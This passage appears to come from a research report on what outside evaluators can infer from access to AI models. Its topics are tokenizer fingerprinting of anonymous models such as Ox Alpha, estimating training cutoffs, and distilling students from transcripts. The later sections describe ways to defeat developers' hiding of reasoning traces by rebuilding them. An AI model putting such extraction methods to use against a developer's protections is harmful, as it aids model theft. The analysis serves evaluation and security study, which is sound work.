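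The two missed pairs were versions of Qwen3.8, which scored 0.54, and dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. The undated versions of those DeepSeek models scored 0.79 in the first group. Chen could not determine whether the tokenizer, the wrapper or OpenRouter's routing caused the low scores. Routing may well have affected other scores in the study, since one Qwen3 pair scored anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00 on identical texts.

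An evaluator who queries the developer directly would avoid some of these problems, because the requests don't pass through a reseller and the developer can raise the rate limit. The test also needs only 180 requests (three rounds of 30 texts on two models), which take about two seconds at the rate limit for GPT-6 Astra's lowest customer tier. The threshold of 0.725 comes from only 12 pairs on one service, so an evaluator should check which texts don't fit the pattern before drawing conclusions from an intermediate score.

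### Why a match does not mean shared weights

The tokenizer runs before the network, so two networks with completely different weights will produce identical input token counts if they share a tokenizer and wrapper. A high score is good evidence that the developer reused both, but no evidence that one model was derived from the other.

A perfect score does not mean that two models are the same. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2, one of Chen's pairs, scored 1.00. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, while GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion and uses 18 billion. They also have different designs for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another.

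Different developers can also share much of a tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by copying 100,000 merges (the rules that join smaller pieces of text into tokens) from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and adding 27,744 more. Several research groups have adopted the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an open model, without changing it. A partial match can therefore lead an evaluator to attribute a model to the wrong company.

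A mismatch is just as hard to interpret, since a developer can put a new wrapper around an old model, and a reseller can report whatever counts it likes. To identify the model itself, an evaluator has to examine its answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, compares how often models give each of several possible one-token answers. The method is designed for customers who suspect a reseller has swapped in a different model. Shared wrong answers to Li's factual questions also suggest that two models are related.

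### The Ox Alpha test

On 20 August 2026, a free, anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a programming tool. Testers published their guesses before the developer came forward less than a week later, so the case is an unusually clean test of the method.

A developer known as unclecode built modelprint, a tool that sends nine probes to an anonymous interface and compares the responses with those of known models. SiliconANGLE reported that Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine probes, including all four token counts after adjustment for the wrapper. No other developer's model matched more than two of the four token counts. unclecode warned that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a company can run two different models on the same system.

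Other testers reached different conclusions from the same kind of evidence. One reading of the token counts pointed to cl100k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The technology site tbreak reported that the researcher Robert Lukoszko had matched Ox Alpha to Microsoft's Phi and MAI models and ruled out the leading Chinese developers. Some people suspected Xiaomi, which had previewed unbranded models before.

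On 26 August, Z.ai released the model as GLM-5.3-Flash, and TechNode reported that the company had confirmed it was Ox Alpha. unclecode's tool had identified the right developer but matched the model to GLM-5.3, a separate model that Z.ai had released on 14 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), the new model had a different architecture from Z.ai's earlier ones, so unclecode's warning was also correct.

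The February test of Pony Alpha may explain the OpenAI reading. In davedean's results, GLM-4 and Llama 3 gave the same token count on 11 of the 17 strings, including all the English text and code. They differed only on the long number, the Chinese and Russian texts, and two control markers. Since Llama 3's tokenizer contains all of GPT-3.5's merges, a tester who relied mainly on English and code could easily mistake a GLM tokenizer for OpenAI's. Lukoszko may have used quite different strings, so this is a guess.

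One success is also too little evidence to judge how reliable modelprint is. Four token counts are far fewer than the 20 Chen required, and the tool matched Ox Alpha on only two of the five probes that did not involve tokens. People who suspected Z.ai had other evidence. The newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* listed the way the model processed video, answers almost identical to those of Z.ai's models, and the company's habit of testing unreleased models in public. Because a single fingerprint is rarely decisive, an assessor should expect a determined outsider to combine such clues.

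### What a full tokenizer would reveal about training data

An outsider with a complete copy of a developer's tokenizer could also estimate what text the developer trained it on. Hayase and colleagues showed how to do this for tokenizers built with byte-pair encoding, as almost all are.

Byte-pair encoding starts with single bytes, each roughly a character. It finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The result is an ordered list of merges, and the order depends on the sample.

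Suppose the sample contained only English and computer code. An outsider takes equal amounts of each and counts four pairs.

| Pair | Occurrences in English | Occurrences in code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 40 | 10 |
| Semicolon + line break | 0 | 50 |
| i + n | 30 | 20 |
| Opening bracket + closing bracket | 0 | 45 |

Let c be the share of code in the developer's sample. If the first merge was the semicolon with the line break, that pair must have been at least as common as t + h:

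50c ≥ 40(1 − c) + 10c, so c ≥ 0.5

If the next merge was i + n, that pair must have been at least as common as the two brackets:

30(1 − c) + 20c ≥ 45c, so c ≤ 0.55

Two merges already narrow the share of code to between 50% and 55%. Hayase and colleagues apply the same method to up to 30,000 merges, comparing each with all the competing pairs at that step. Their text samples never match the developer's exactly, so some of the inequalities conflict, and they use a solver to find the proportions that violate them least. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon and a line break, a clear sign that the tokenizer's training data contained substantial code.

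They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves, so they knew the right answer. They also tested two simpler methods that ignore the order of the merges. The errors below are for mixtures of ten languages, each with an average share of 10%, and are converted from the published squared errors into percentage points.

| Method | Information about the tokenizer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
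| Merge order | The ordered list of merges | 0.015 points |
| Token classification | The vocabulary, in any order | 5 points |
| Encoding efficiency | How many tokens each language takes | 7 points |
| Random guess | None | 12 points |

The 0.015 figure is too optimistic for a real case, because the researchers estimated the counts from the same kind of web text they had used for training. When they used Wikipedia instead, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points, still far better than either simpler method.

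The method estimated that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English text, up from 3% for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which was trained mostly on code (63%). The model's own training data can have a different mix. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer data for the first LLaMA model, but Meta had reported 4.5% for the model itself. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate sample. They also suggest that a tokenizer can be an early sign of a developer's priorities, because developers often design tokenizers with future models in mind.

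Anthropic published the tokenizer for its first two generations of Claude models but has kept the later ones private, so the later ones are a good test of how much outsiders can learn from token counts. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* used Anthropic's free counter to count the tokens in 276,640 candidate words and fragments, mostly from other companies' published tokenizers, and confirmed 36,495 of them as single tokens.

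*ctok* has since gone further, using over two million recorded token counts for each of two Claude vocabularies. Its November 2026 version contains 48,813 pieces for the vocabulary Anthropic used up to Opus 4.6 and 15,283 for the one introduced with Opus 4.7. For both, it reproduced the token counts of all 250 program files that Land had held out from the reconstruction.

But the order of the merges is still unknown, because many different orders would produce the same counts. *ctok* finds the split with the fewest tokens, which isn't guaranteed to match how Anthropic's tokenizer splits the text. If Anthropic's tokenizer also works that way, there may be no merge list to recover. *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* describes an older method of having the model copy a text and watching the answer arrive one token at a time. This gives the boundaries between tokens, but not the merge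 order.

With counts alone, an evaluator is therefore limited to the two simpler methods, whose errors are more than half the size of the shares they try to estimate. The counts do show how efficiently the tokenizer handles each language. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared translations of the same sentences and found that Amharic takes 7.4 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer. If an unreleased model needed only three times as many, the developer would probably have included much more Amharic when it built the new tokenizer, but the evaluator could not tell how much more.

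### What an evaluator learns when the developer is known

For an evaluator who knows the developer, the most useful fact is whether the tokenizer is new. The network's first and last matrices each have one row per token, so an old network does not fit a new vocabulary. A developer can replace the rows and train further, but it is usually easier to change the tokenizer before pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A new tokenizer therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the developer has done a new pretraining run. A rival would care more about the new run than about the tokenizer itself, because it may bring a larger improvement than further training of an existing model would.

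An evaluator can infer very little from finding that an unreleased model uses an earlier model's tokenizer, because developers reuse tokenizers for new networks. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5's for GPT-4. Anthropic kept one vocabulary from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6, about two years in which it released models of several sizes.

Opus 4.7 is a recent example of a tokenizer change. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the same text through Anthropic's token counter and got 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7 and 5,039 for Opus 4.6, an increase of 46%. For a 30-page PDF, the increase was only 8%. Anthropic had announced the new tokenizer at launch and said it would increase token counts by 0% to 35%. The counts show that the tokenizer changed, but not whether Anthropic pretrained a new network or adapted an existing one.

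Anthropic kept the price per token the same when it changed the tokenizer, so Willison expected Opus 4.7 to cost about 40% more for the same text. An evaluator with access before launch could have measured the increase in tokens, but would have needed the price to calculate the final bill.

Token counts also reveal the length of the developer's hidden instructions, though not their content. If a one-word message is counted as 2,014 tokens, the developer has added roughly 2,000 tokens of instructions, and if the count for the same message later changes, someone has edited them.

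If the model later goes on sale, the evaluator's only advantage over customers is learning this earlier, as with the size estimates. Querying more checkpoints from the same training run adds nothing, because a run normally keeps one tokenizer. But if an internal-only model has a tokenizer that no product uses, the evaluator has good reason to think the developer is already working on a new generation of models.

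## Dating the training data

An evaluator can use a model's text output alone to estimate its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The evaluator asks about events that nobody could have predicted, sorts the answers by the month of the event, and looks for the month when the model stops getting them right. For example, the evaluator could ask which executive a gunman killed outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Asking for the date of the Jewish New Year would not help, because calendars list it years ahead.

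### Finding the drop

Suppose an evaluator asks 30 questions about each month from January to June.

| Month | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The training data seems to stop around the end of March, and the few correct answers after that are probably lucky guesses.

Real counts would be noisier. If a model has a 60% chance of correctly answering each of the 30 questions about a month before its cutoff, the standard deviation of its monthly count is √(30 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.7, so nearly all of these months would give between 13 and 23 correct answers. Months after the cutoff would rarely give more than five. These ranges don't overlap, so 30 questions per month are enough to identify the cutoff month.

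There are too few questions to identify the exact day the training data ended. If it ended in the middle of April, the evaluator would expect about 10 correct answers for that month, but chance could make the count anything from 6 to 14. Each extra day of data adds only about half a correct answer, so a count of 10 fits any end date from roughly 8 to 22 April. Four times as many questions would halve that range of dates.

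A gradual decline in accuracy is harder to date than a sudden one. If the monthly counts of correct answers went 18, 15, 11, 6, 2, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the 15 was the start of the decline or an ordinary month. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in a single month takes about 100 questions. The evaluator also has to decide whether "cutoff" means the start of the decline or the end.

### LLMLagBench

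Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, ran this kind of test on 35 models, using 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025. That is about seven questions a week, close to the 30 a month in the example. They had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items, then checked the drafts by hand and kept one in five. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two people.

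To find the drops, the researchers used PELT, an algorithm that cuts a timeline into segments. In its usual form, it chooses the cuts that minimize the sum of each score's squared distance from its segment's average, plus a fixed penalty for every cut. In the six-month example, every month is 8 away from the overall average of 10, so the sum without a cut is 6 × 8² = 384. A cut after March reduces the sum to zero, so PELT makes that cut if the penalty is below 384. A second cut would add another penalty without reducing the sum further. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how many drops there are.

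The table compares the results for seven models with the dates their developers declared and the dates the models gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
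| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | October 2023 | July 2024 |

Developers had declared a date for 23 of the 35 models. The last drop came before that date for 17 of them, in the same month for three, and later for three. The median gap was three months and the largest was 17 months.

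Measured dates probably tend to be early because people keep writing about an event for months or years. Data collected soon after the event contains few texts about it, and a model may not retain a fact that appears so rarely. Small models retain less, which would explain why the smaller Gemma model's drop came four months before the larger one's last drop.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found the same tendency with a different test. Jia asked models 20 times about each month which way the market had moved, and set the cutoff at the last month for which they still tended to recall an outcome. Of the seven models with a measurable cutoff and an official date, five had a measured cutoff three to eight months before the official one, one matched exactly, and one was a month late. An evaluator who finds a drop in March should suspect that the developer collected data until some time between March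 and the autumn.

An early drop can have causes other than the end of a training phase. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first drop, in February 2023, may mark the end of its initial pretraining, with selective updates afterward. But models from nine developers show a drop in that month, and it is unlikely that so many companies stopped collecting data at the same time. A change in the questions, or in the news available on the web, seems a more likely cause. Running the same questions on several other models would let an evaluator identify shared drops and ignore them.

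### Different cutoffs within one model

Training data comes from many sources, and a model can be more up to date on one than on another. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, call the date of the version of a source that a model matches best its effective cutoff for that source. They collected 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from 2016 to 2023, then checked which month's versions gave each open model the lowest perplexity:

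perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A text whose tokens have an average log-probability of −2 has a perplexity of about 7.4. If a version of the text from another month averages −1.5, its perplexity is about 4.5, and the model's training data probably contained more text like that version.

The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were older versions, most of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain a lot of old text. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ slightly. By contrast, models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, had an effective cutoff in that month.

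This method needs the log-probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. An interface that returns log-probabilities for the model's answers may not return them for the prompt. If the interface returns only text, the evaluator is limited to asking separate sets of questions about different subjects.

Tests on different subjects can give very different dates for the same model. Meta's declared cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B is December 2023, and the last drop in the model's performance on LLMLagBench's news questions falls in September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on monthly economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions in the US, and its accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021. For GPT-5, the same test matched OpenAI's declared date of September 2024 to the quarter. An evaluator who tests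 only one subject could be wrong by years without noticing.

### What else can shift the date

Web search has to be off, as it does for Li's factual questions, because otherwise there may be no drop. Jia reports that several interfaces in 2026 turn on search or other tools by default.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, can also contain recent facts. It often includes the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that many open models insert that date automatically and that none of 11 widely used testing programs keeps it constant. When only the date changed, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. That is about two answers in 30, too few to hide a fall from 18 to 2. But the test questions had nothing to do with dates,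 and answers about recent events may be more sensitive to the date in the prompt.

Refusals can cause a drop at a date before the training data ends. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the LLMLagBench questions about events after its last drop. If a developer trained a model to decline questions about anything after a chosen date, the drop would appear at that date even if the data included later events.

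Multiple-choice questions partly solve this problem. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 answer options that each included a claim to know the fact or to be guessing. GPT-5 chose a guessing option for 46% of the facts from the period it knew about. When the researchers asked about those facts without the claims, it answered 75% correctly, compared with 33% for later facts and about 27% expected by chance. An evaluator who accepted "I don't know" as an answer would have missed most of this knowledge.

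Developers can also add recent data to an older model. OLMo 2, an open model, was pretrained in two stages on different data. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, prompted it with "In [year] there" and recorded the first year for which "is" or "will" was a more likely next word than "was". In the one-billion-parameter version, that year moved from 2021 to 2023 between the two stages, although the network was the same. In a test with dated events, a small amount of later data might look like a period of partial knowledge before the final drop.

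The estimated cutoff also depends on the evaluator's choices. Jia tried several thresholds for deciding when a model no longer recalled a month. The estimate moved by at most one month for nine of the 12 models with a measurable cutoff, but by as much as nine months for Kimi K2.6.

### Models' statements about themselves

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, though much easier than inferring the date. gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years before the one OpenAI declared. van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo 2 learned during instruction training, after pretraining had ended, which year to give as the current one. Adding a line to the system prompt changed the answer with a 94.6% success rate across 351 target years. Some developers write a cutoff into the system prompt, and the model may just repeat it.

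Hunter Alpha shows how a model's statement about its training cutoff can mislead people. The anonymous model appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026. A week later, Reuters reported in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) that developers suspected it was an early version of DeepSeek's V4. According to the report, the model described itself as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Its profile page listed a trillion parameters and a maximum input of a million tokens, both matching rumors about V4. The engineer Daniel Dewhurst thought its style of reasoning was the strongest clue. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, disagreed because he had found differences from DeepSeek's existing models in architecture and token handling.

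Ozkul was right. Later that day, Xiaomi revealed that the model was its own, as Reuters reported in an article that The Standard also ran, under the title *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Xiaomi describes Hunter Alpha as "an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro", which has over a trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens of input.

The specifications on the profile page were therefore accurate, but they fitted more than one company's model, and the cutoff may have too. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a cutoff of about May 2025 for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, based on the company's summary of its training data, so even a careful measurement of Hunter Alpha might have pointed to DeepSeek. Competing developers collect data at about the same time. If a dozen months were equally likely, two unrelated models would share a cutoff month one time in 12. A shared cutoff is therefore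 weak evidence of who made a model, and it is even weaker evidence when the models only state the same cutoff.

### What a cutoff tells an evaluator

An evaluator who knows who developed a new model can use the cutoff to judge whether it was built on an older base. DeepSeek's V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1 all have their last drop in July 2024, although V3.1 came out in August 2025. This suggests that DeepSeek kept improving one pretrained network instead of pretraining a new one.

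The inference can fail in either direction, because a developer can train a new network on old data or add newer data to an old network, as the second stage of OLMo 2's pretraining shows. The case for a new base is stronger if the tokenizer has changed as well. An evaluator can also combine the cutoff with test scores to judge how fast the developer is progressing.

The cutoff also shows roughly when the developer stopped collecting data, but it doesn't reliably predict when the model will launch. By the dates Pęzik and colleagues list, Claude Sonnet 4 came out four months after its declared cutoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash six months after, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o ten months after.

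Running the test adds little time or expense to an evaluation. At the rate limit for GPT-6 Astra's lowest customer tier, an evaluator can send 1,713 questions in less than half a minute. Jia's full audit, which measures more than the cutoff, cost $19 to $30 for two mid-priced commercial models. Writing the questions takes longer, because the evaluator needs new ones for the months just before the test. These questions, like Li's, would be hard for a developer to spot in its logs.

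Many developers publish their models' training cutoffs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had declared cutoffs for all their models in LLMLagBench, whereas Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had not. For some models, Anthropic gives both a training data cutoff and an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's cutoff to the day, more precisely than an evaluator could measure it with 30 questions a month.

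An evaluator gains little from estimating the training cutoff of a model that will soon go on sale. The cutoff reveals more about an internal-only model. If it is much later than the cutoff of any model on sale, it would suggest that the developer has already trained the next generation. A new tokenizer would suggest the same.

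## Training another model on evaluation outputs

The measurements described so far reveal facts about a model, but a rival could also use the model's answers to train its own. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor could do the same with an evaluator's transcripts if it had enough of them and they contained the right material.

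### From answers to a trained student

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on only 1,000 examples and published every step. They started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them mathematics problems, and sent each one to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Google's interface still returned reasoning traces at the time, so they saved each trace with its answer.

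The researchers then filtered the results. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581, and dropping every question that either of two open models could solve left 24,496. They chose a final set of 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favoring those with long traces. They kept wrong answers, and their grading model judged only 53.6% of the final set correct.

The last step is fine-tuning. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It reads a question and predicts the teacher's text one token at a time. For each token, the training program calculates a penalty:

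penalty = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the teacher wrote "Paris" and the student gave that token a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty, so the student becomes slightly more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Training on all 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

Someone who also has the teacher's log-probabilities can train the student on more than the token that happened to come up. The penalty then becomes a sum over the whole vocabulary, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's:

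penalty = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + pₙ log qₙ)

The toy model described earlier gives Paris a probability of 0.844, Lyon 0.114 and Rome 0.042. These probabilities immediately show the student that Lyon is nearly three times as likely as Rome. A single answer of "Paris" gives the student no information about the other two cities, and establishing that ratio from answers alone would take hundreds of repeats.

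Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial interfaces don't return enough information to do this. An evaluator who sees log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens could do much of this matching. But comparing the probabilities directly would require the student and teacher to share a tokenizer, and rival developers often have their own.

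Raw reasoning traces help in a simpler way, by giving the student model more to imitate. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace can contain thousands of tokens of worked steps.

### How many examples a student needs

The table lists student models with 32 billion parameters, trained on different amounts of data. The scores come from Muennighoff and colleagues and from *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025). AIME is an American math competition for strong high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

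| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DistilQwen2.5-32B-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 105,000 | 70.0% | 93.8% | 62.1% |
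| OpenThinker-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 | 66.0% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The first thousand examples added about 23 points on AIME, and 800 times as much data added about 23 more. The comparison is rough because the teachers differ. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model on it many times. The scores ranged from 60% to 80% and averaged about 70%, so gaps of a few points in the AIME column mean little.

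The choice of training examples matters as well as their number. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model on 1,000 examples chosen from a pool of 59,000, and it scored 50.0% on AIME. With 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool, the score was 36.7%. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, which isn't clearly better than 50.0%, and took 394 processor-hours instead of seven.

The largest experiment in the table comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples in two or three passes. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model 55.5% and the 14-billion-parameter model 69.7%. R1 itself scored 79.8%. The same survey lists a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement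 learning alone, without R1's outputs. It scored 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

A student model can come very close to its teacher on one test without matching it in general. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% on AIME after fine-tuning alone, but 65.7% on GPQA Diamond, well below R1's 71.5%.

Commercial developers work with more data than most of these projects. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (writing as natolambert) estimates that recent fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts with high-quality answers. He argues that this is only the start of the process, because a developer then has to generate more data, filter it and do extensive reinforcement learning.

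### Drawing out old skills and teaching new ones

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student could already reason because it had seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples only activated the skill. Their results fit this idea fairly well. Nearly half of the examples had wrong answers. Those examples can't have taught the student much correct mathematics, but they could still have shown it how to split up a problem and check its steps. If the student had mainly been learning new mathematics, training on 59 times as many examples should also have helped more than it did.

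Activation can't explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek's student, which learned from 800,000 examples, did better than s1 on all three tests. Muennighoff and colleagues also had their untrained student answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer. It still did worse than the trained student, so the training did more than make the student's existing answers consistent.

Facts are the clearest example of what a student model can't already have. A transcript can teach only the facts it contains, and Li's work on model size suggests that models retain a fact poorly if it appears just a few times in training. Skills in a new field are harder to classify. natolambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A developer entering that field could collect prompts, get answers from a leading model and use them for a first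 round of training. It would need enough material from that field, and general reasoning transcripts wouldn't be a substitute.

The s1 student started as an ordinary chat model, whereas an established developer already has a model that reasons at length and would gain little from activating that skill again. Such a developer would therefore gain less from a thousand evaluation transcripts than the jump from 26.7% to 50.0% suggests. The jump better indicates what a small group just starting out would gain, but that group can already use the traces of open models for free.

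The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. natolambert reports that leading open projects have found it very hard to update their training recipes with the strongest available models, and that a smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher. Interconnects mentions many cases of a teacher's outputs making the student worse. Students can also learn unwanted behaviors, such as the needlessly long reasoning that *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

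### When the reasoning is hidden

Customers of flagship models see at most a summary of the reasoning, so a rival who collects transcripts as a customer lacks the full reasoning that s1 and DeepSeek's students learned from. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much this matters. They trained each student on 10,000 questions and varied what came with each answer. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. JEEBench is a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

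| Training material | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1: answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| R1: answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| R1: answers and real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini: answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini: answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini: answers and rebuilt traces | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Training on answers alone made this student worse, and adding OpenAI's own summaries nearly destroyed its performance. Its JEEBench score was twice as high with R1's real traces as with R1's answers alone. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained a point or two from training on R1's answers but dropped from 42.1% to 13.0% on MATH-500 after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers. Hiding the traces therefore effectively hinders the simplest kind of distillation.

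The last row appears to show a way around hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had another model write plausible reasoning to fit each of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and training on it improved the student model. They conclude that hiding reasoning doesn't stop others from stealing the capability.

The paper's data give reason to doubt that conclusion. The model that rebuilt the reasoning had learned from R1's traces, which anyone can obtain. Training the student directly on R1's traces gave 72.2% and 43.7%, almost the same as training it on the rebuilt traces. Llama scored higher on MATH-500 when trained on R1's traces (59.6%) than when trained on the rebuilt ones (52.4%). Much of what the students learned may therefore have come from R1, with GPT-5.4 mini adding little.

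When the researchers used a much weaker model than R1 to rebuild the traces, Qwen scored 73.2% and 31.6%, only two or three points higher than with no training. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to help most when the teacher is far stronger than any model whose reasoning a rival can read. That is the relevant case for an unreleased flagship, but the commercial experiment doesn't test it because GPT-5.4 mini and R1 are about equally strong.

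A small set of transcripts is also less useful for training. The same Qwen student scored 67.0% on MATH-500 when trained on rebuilt traces for 5,000 questions, which was below its untrained score, and 80.8% when trained on traces for 15,000. Collecting 10,000 answers cost $173, so a rival with customer access has no reason to stop at a few thousand, but someone who relies on an evaluator's files can't collect more.

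Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, also rebuilt the reasoning from visible answers and got better results with less data. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, a student model trained with their method scored 8.9 points higher on a set of grade-school mathematics problems and 6.4 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained on the answers alone. With DeepSeek's answers, 1,250 rebuilt traces raised the grade-school score from 27.2% to 51.6%, and 5,000 raised it to 57.9%.

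A single evaluation could reach these amounts, but the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no training in following instructions. It initially scored 0.2% on OpenBookQA, a four-option science test where guessing would score about 25%. It was evidently failing to give answers in the expected form, and much of its later improvement probably came from learning to do so. On GPQA, which also has four options per question, none of the trained students scored above 21%. These gains are weak evidence of what a rival's flagship model would learn.

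Shen and colleagues also reran the Zhang team's method, using a smaller model to rebuild the traces and leaving out the summaries. With DeepSeek's answers as the source, the student scored 28.5% on the grade-school problems, barely above its score before training. How well rebuilt traces work therefore depends on details that a rival would have to work out.

In both studies, students trained on rebuilt traces sometimes did better than students trained on the teacher's real ones. Shen and colleagues found this in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real traces contain dead ends, while rebuilt ones go straight to the answer. If so, the student benefits from clean worked solutions, which a rival could also get from an open model, and the rebuilt traces don't reveal the teacher's hidden reasoning.

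natolambert takes a stricter view and says that data without the original reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on. Those tokens are also becoming harder to obtain. *RECAST* (2026) found that previously published ways of exposing them no longer work on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

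| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agent-based coding and tool use |

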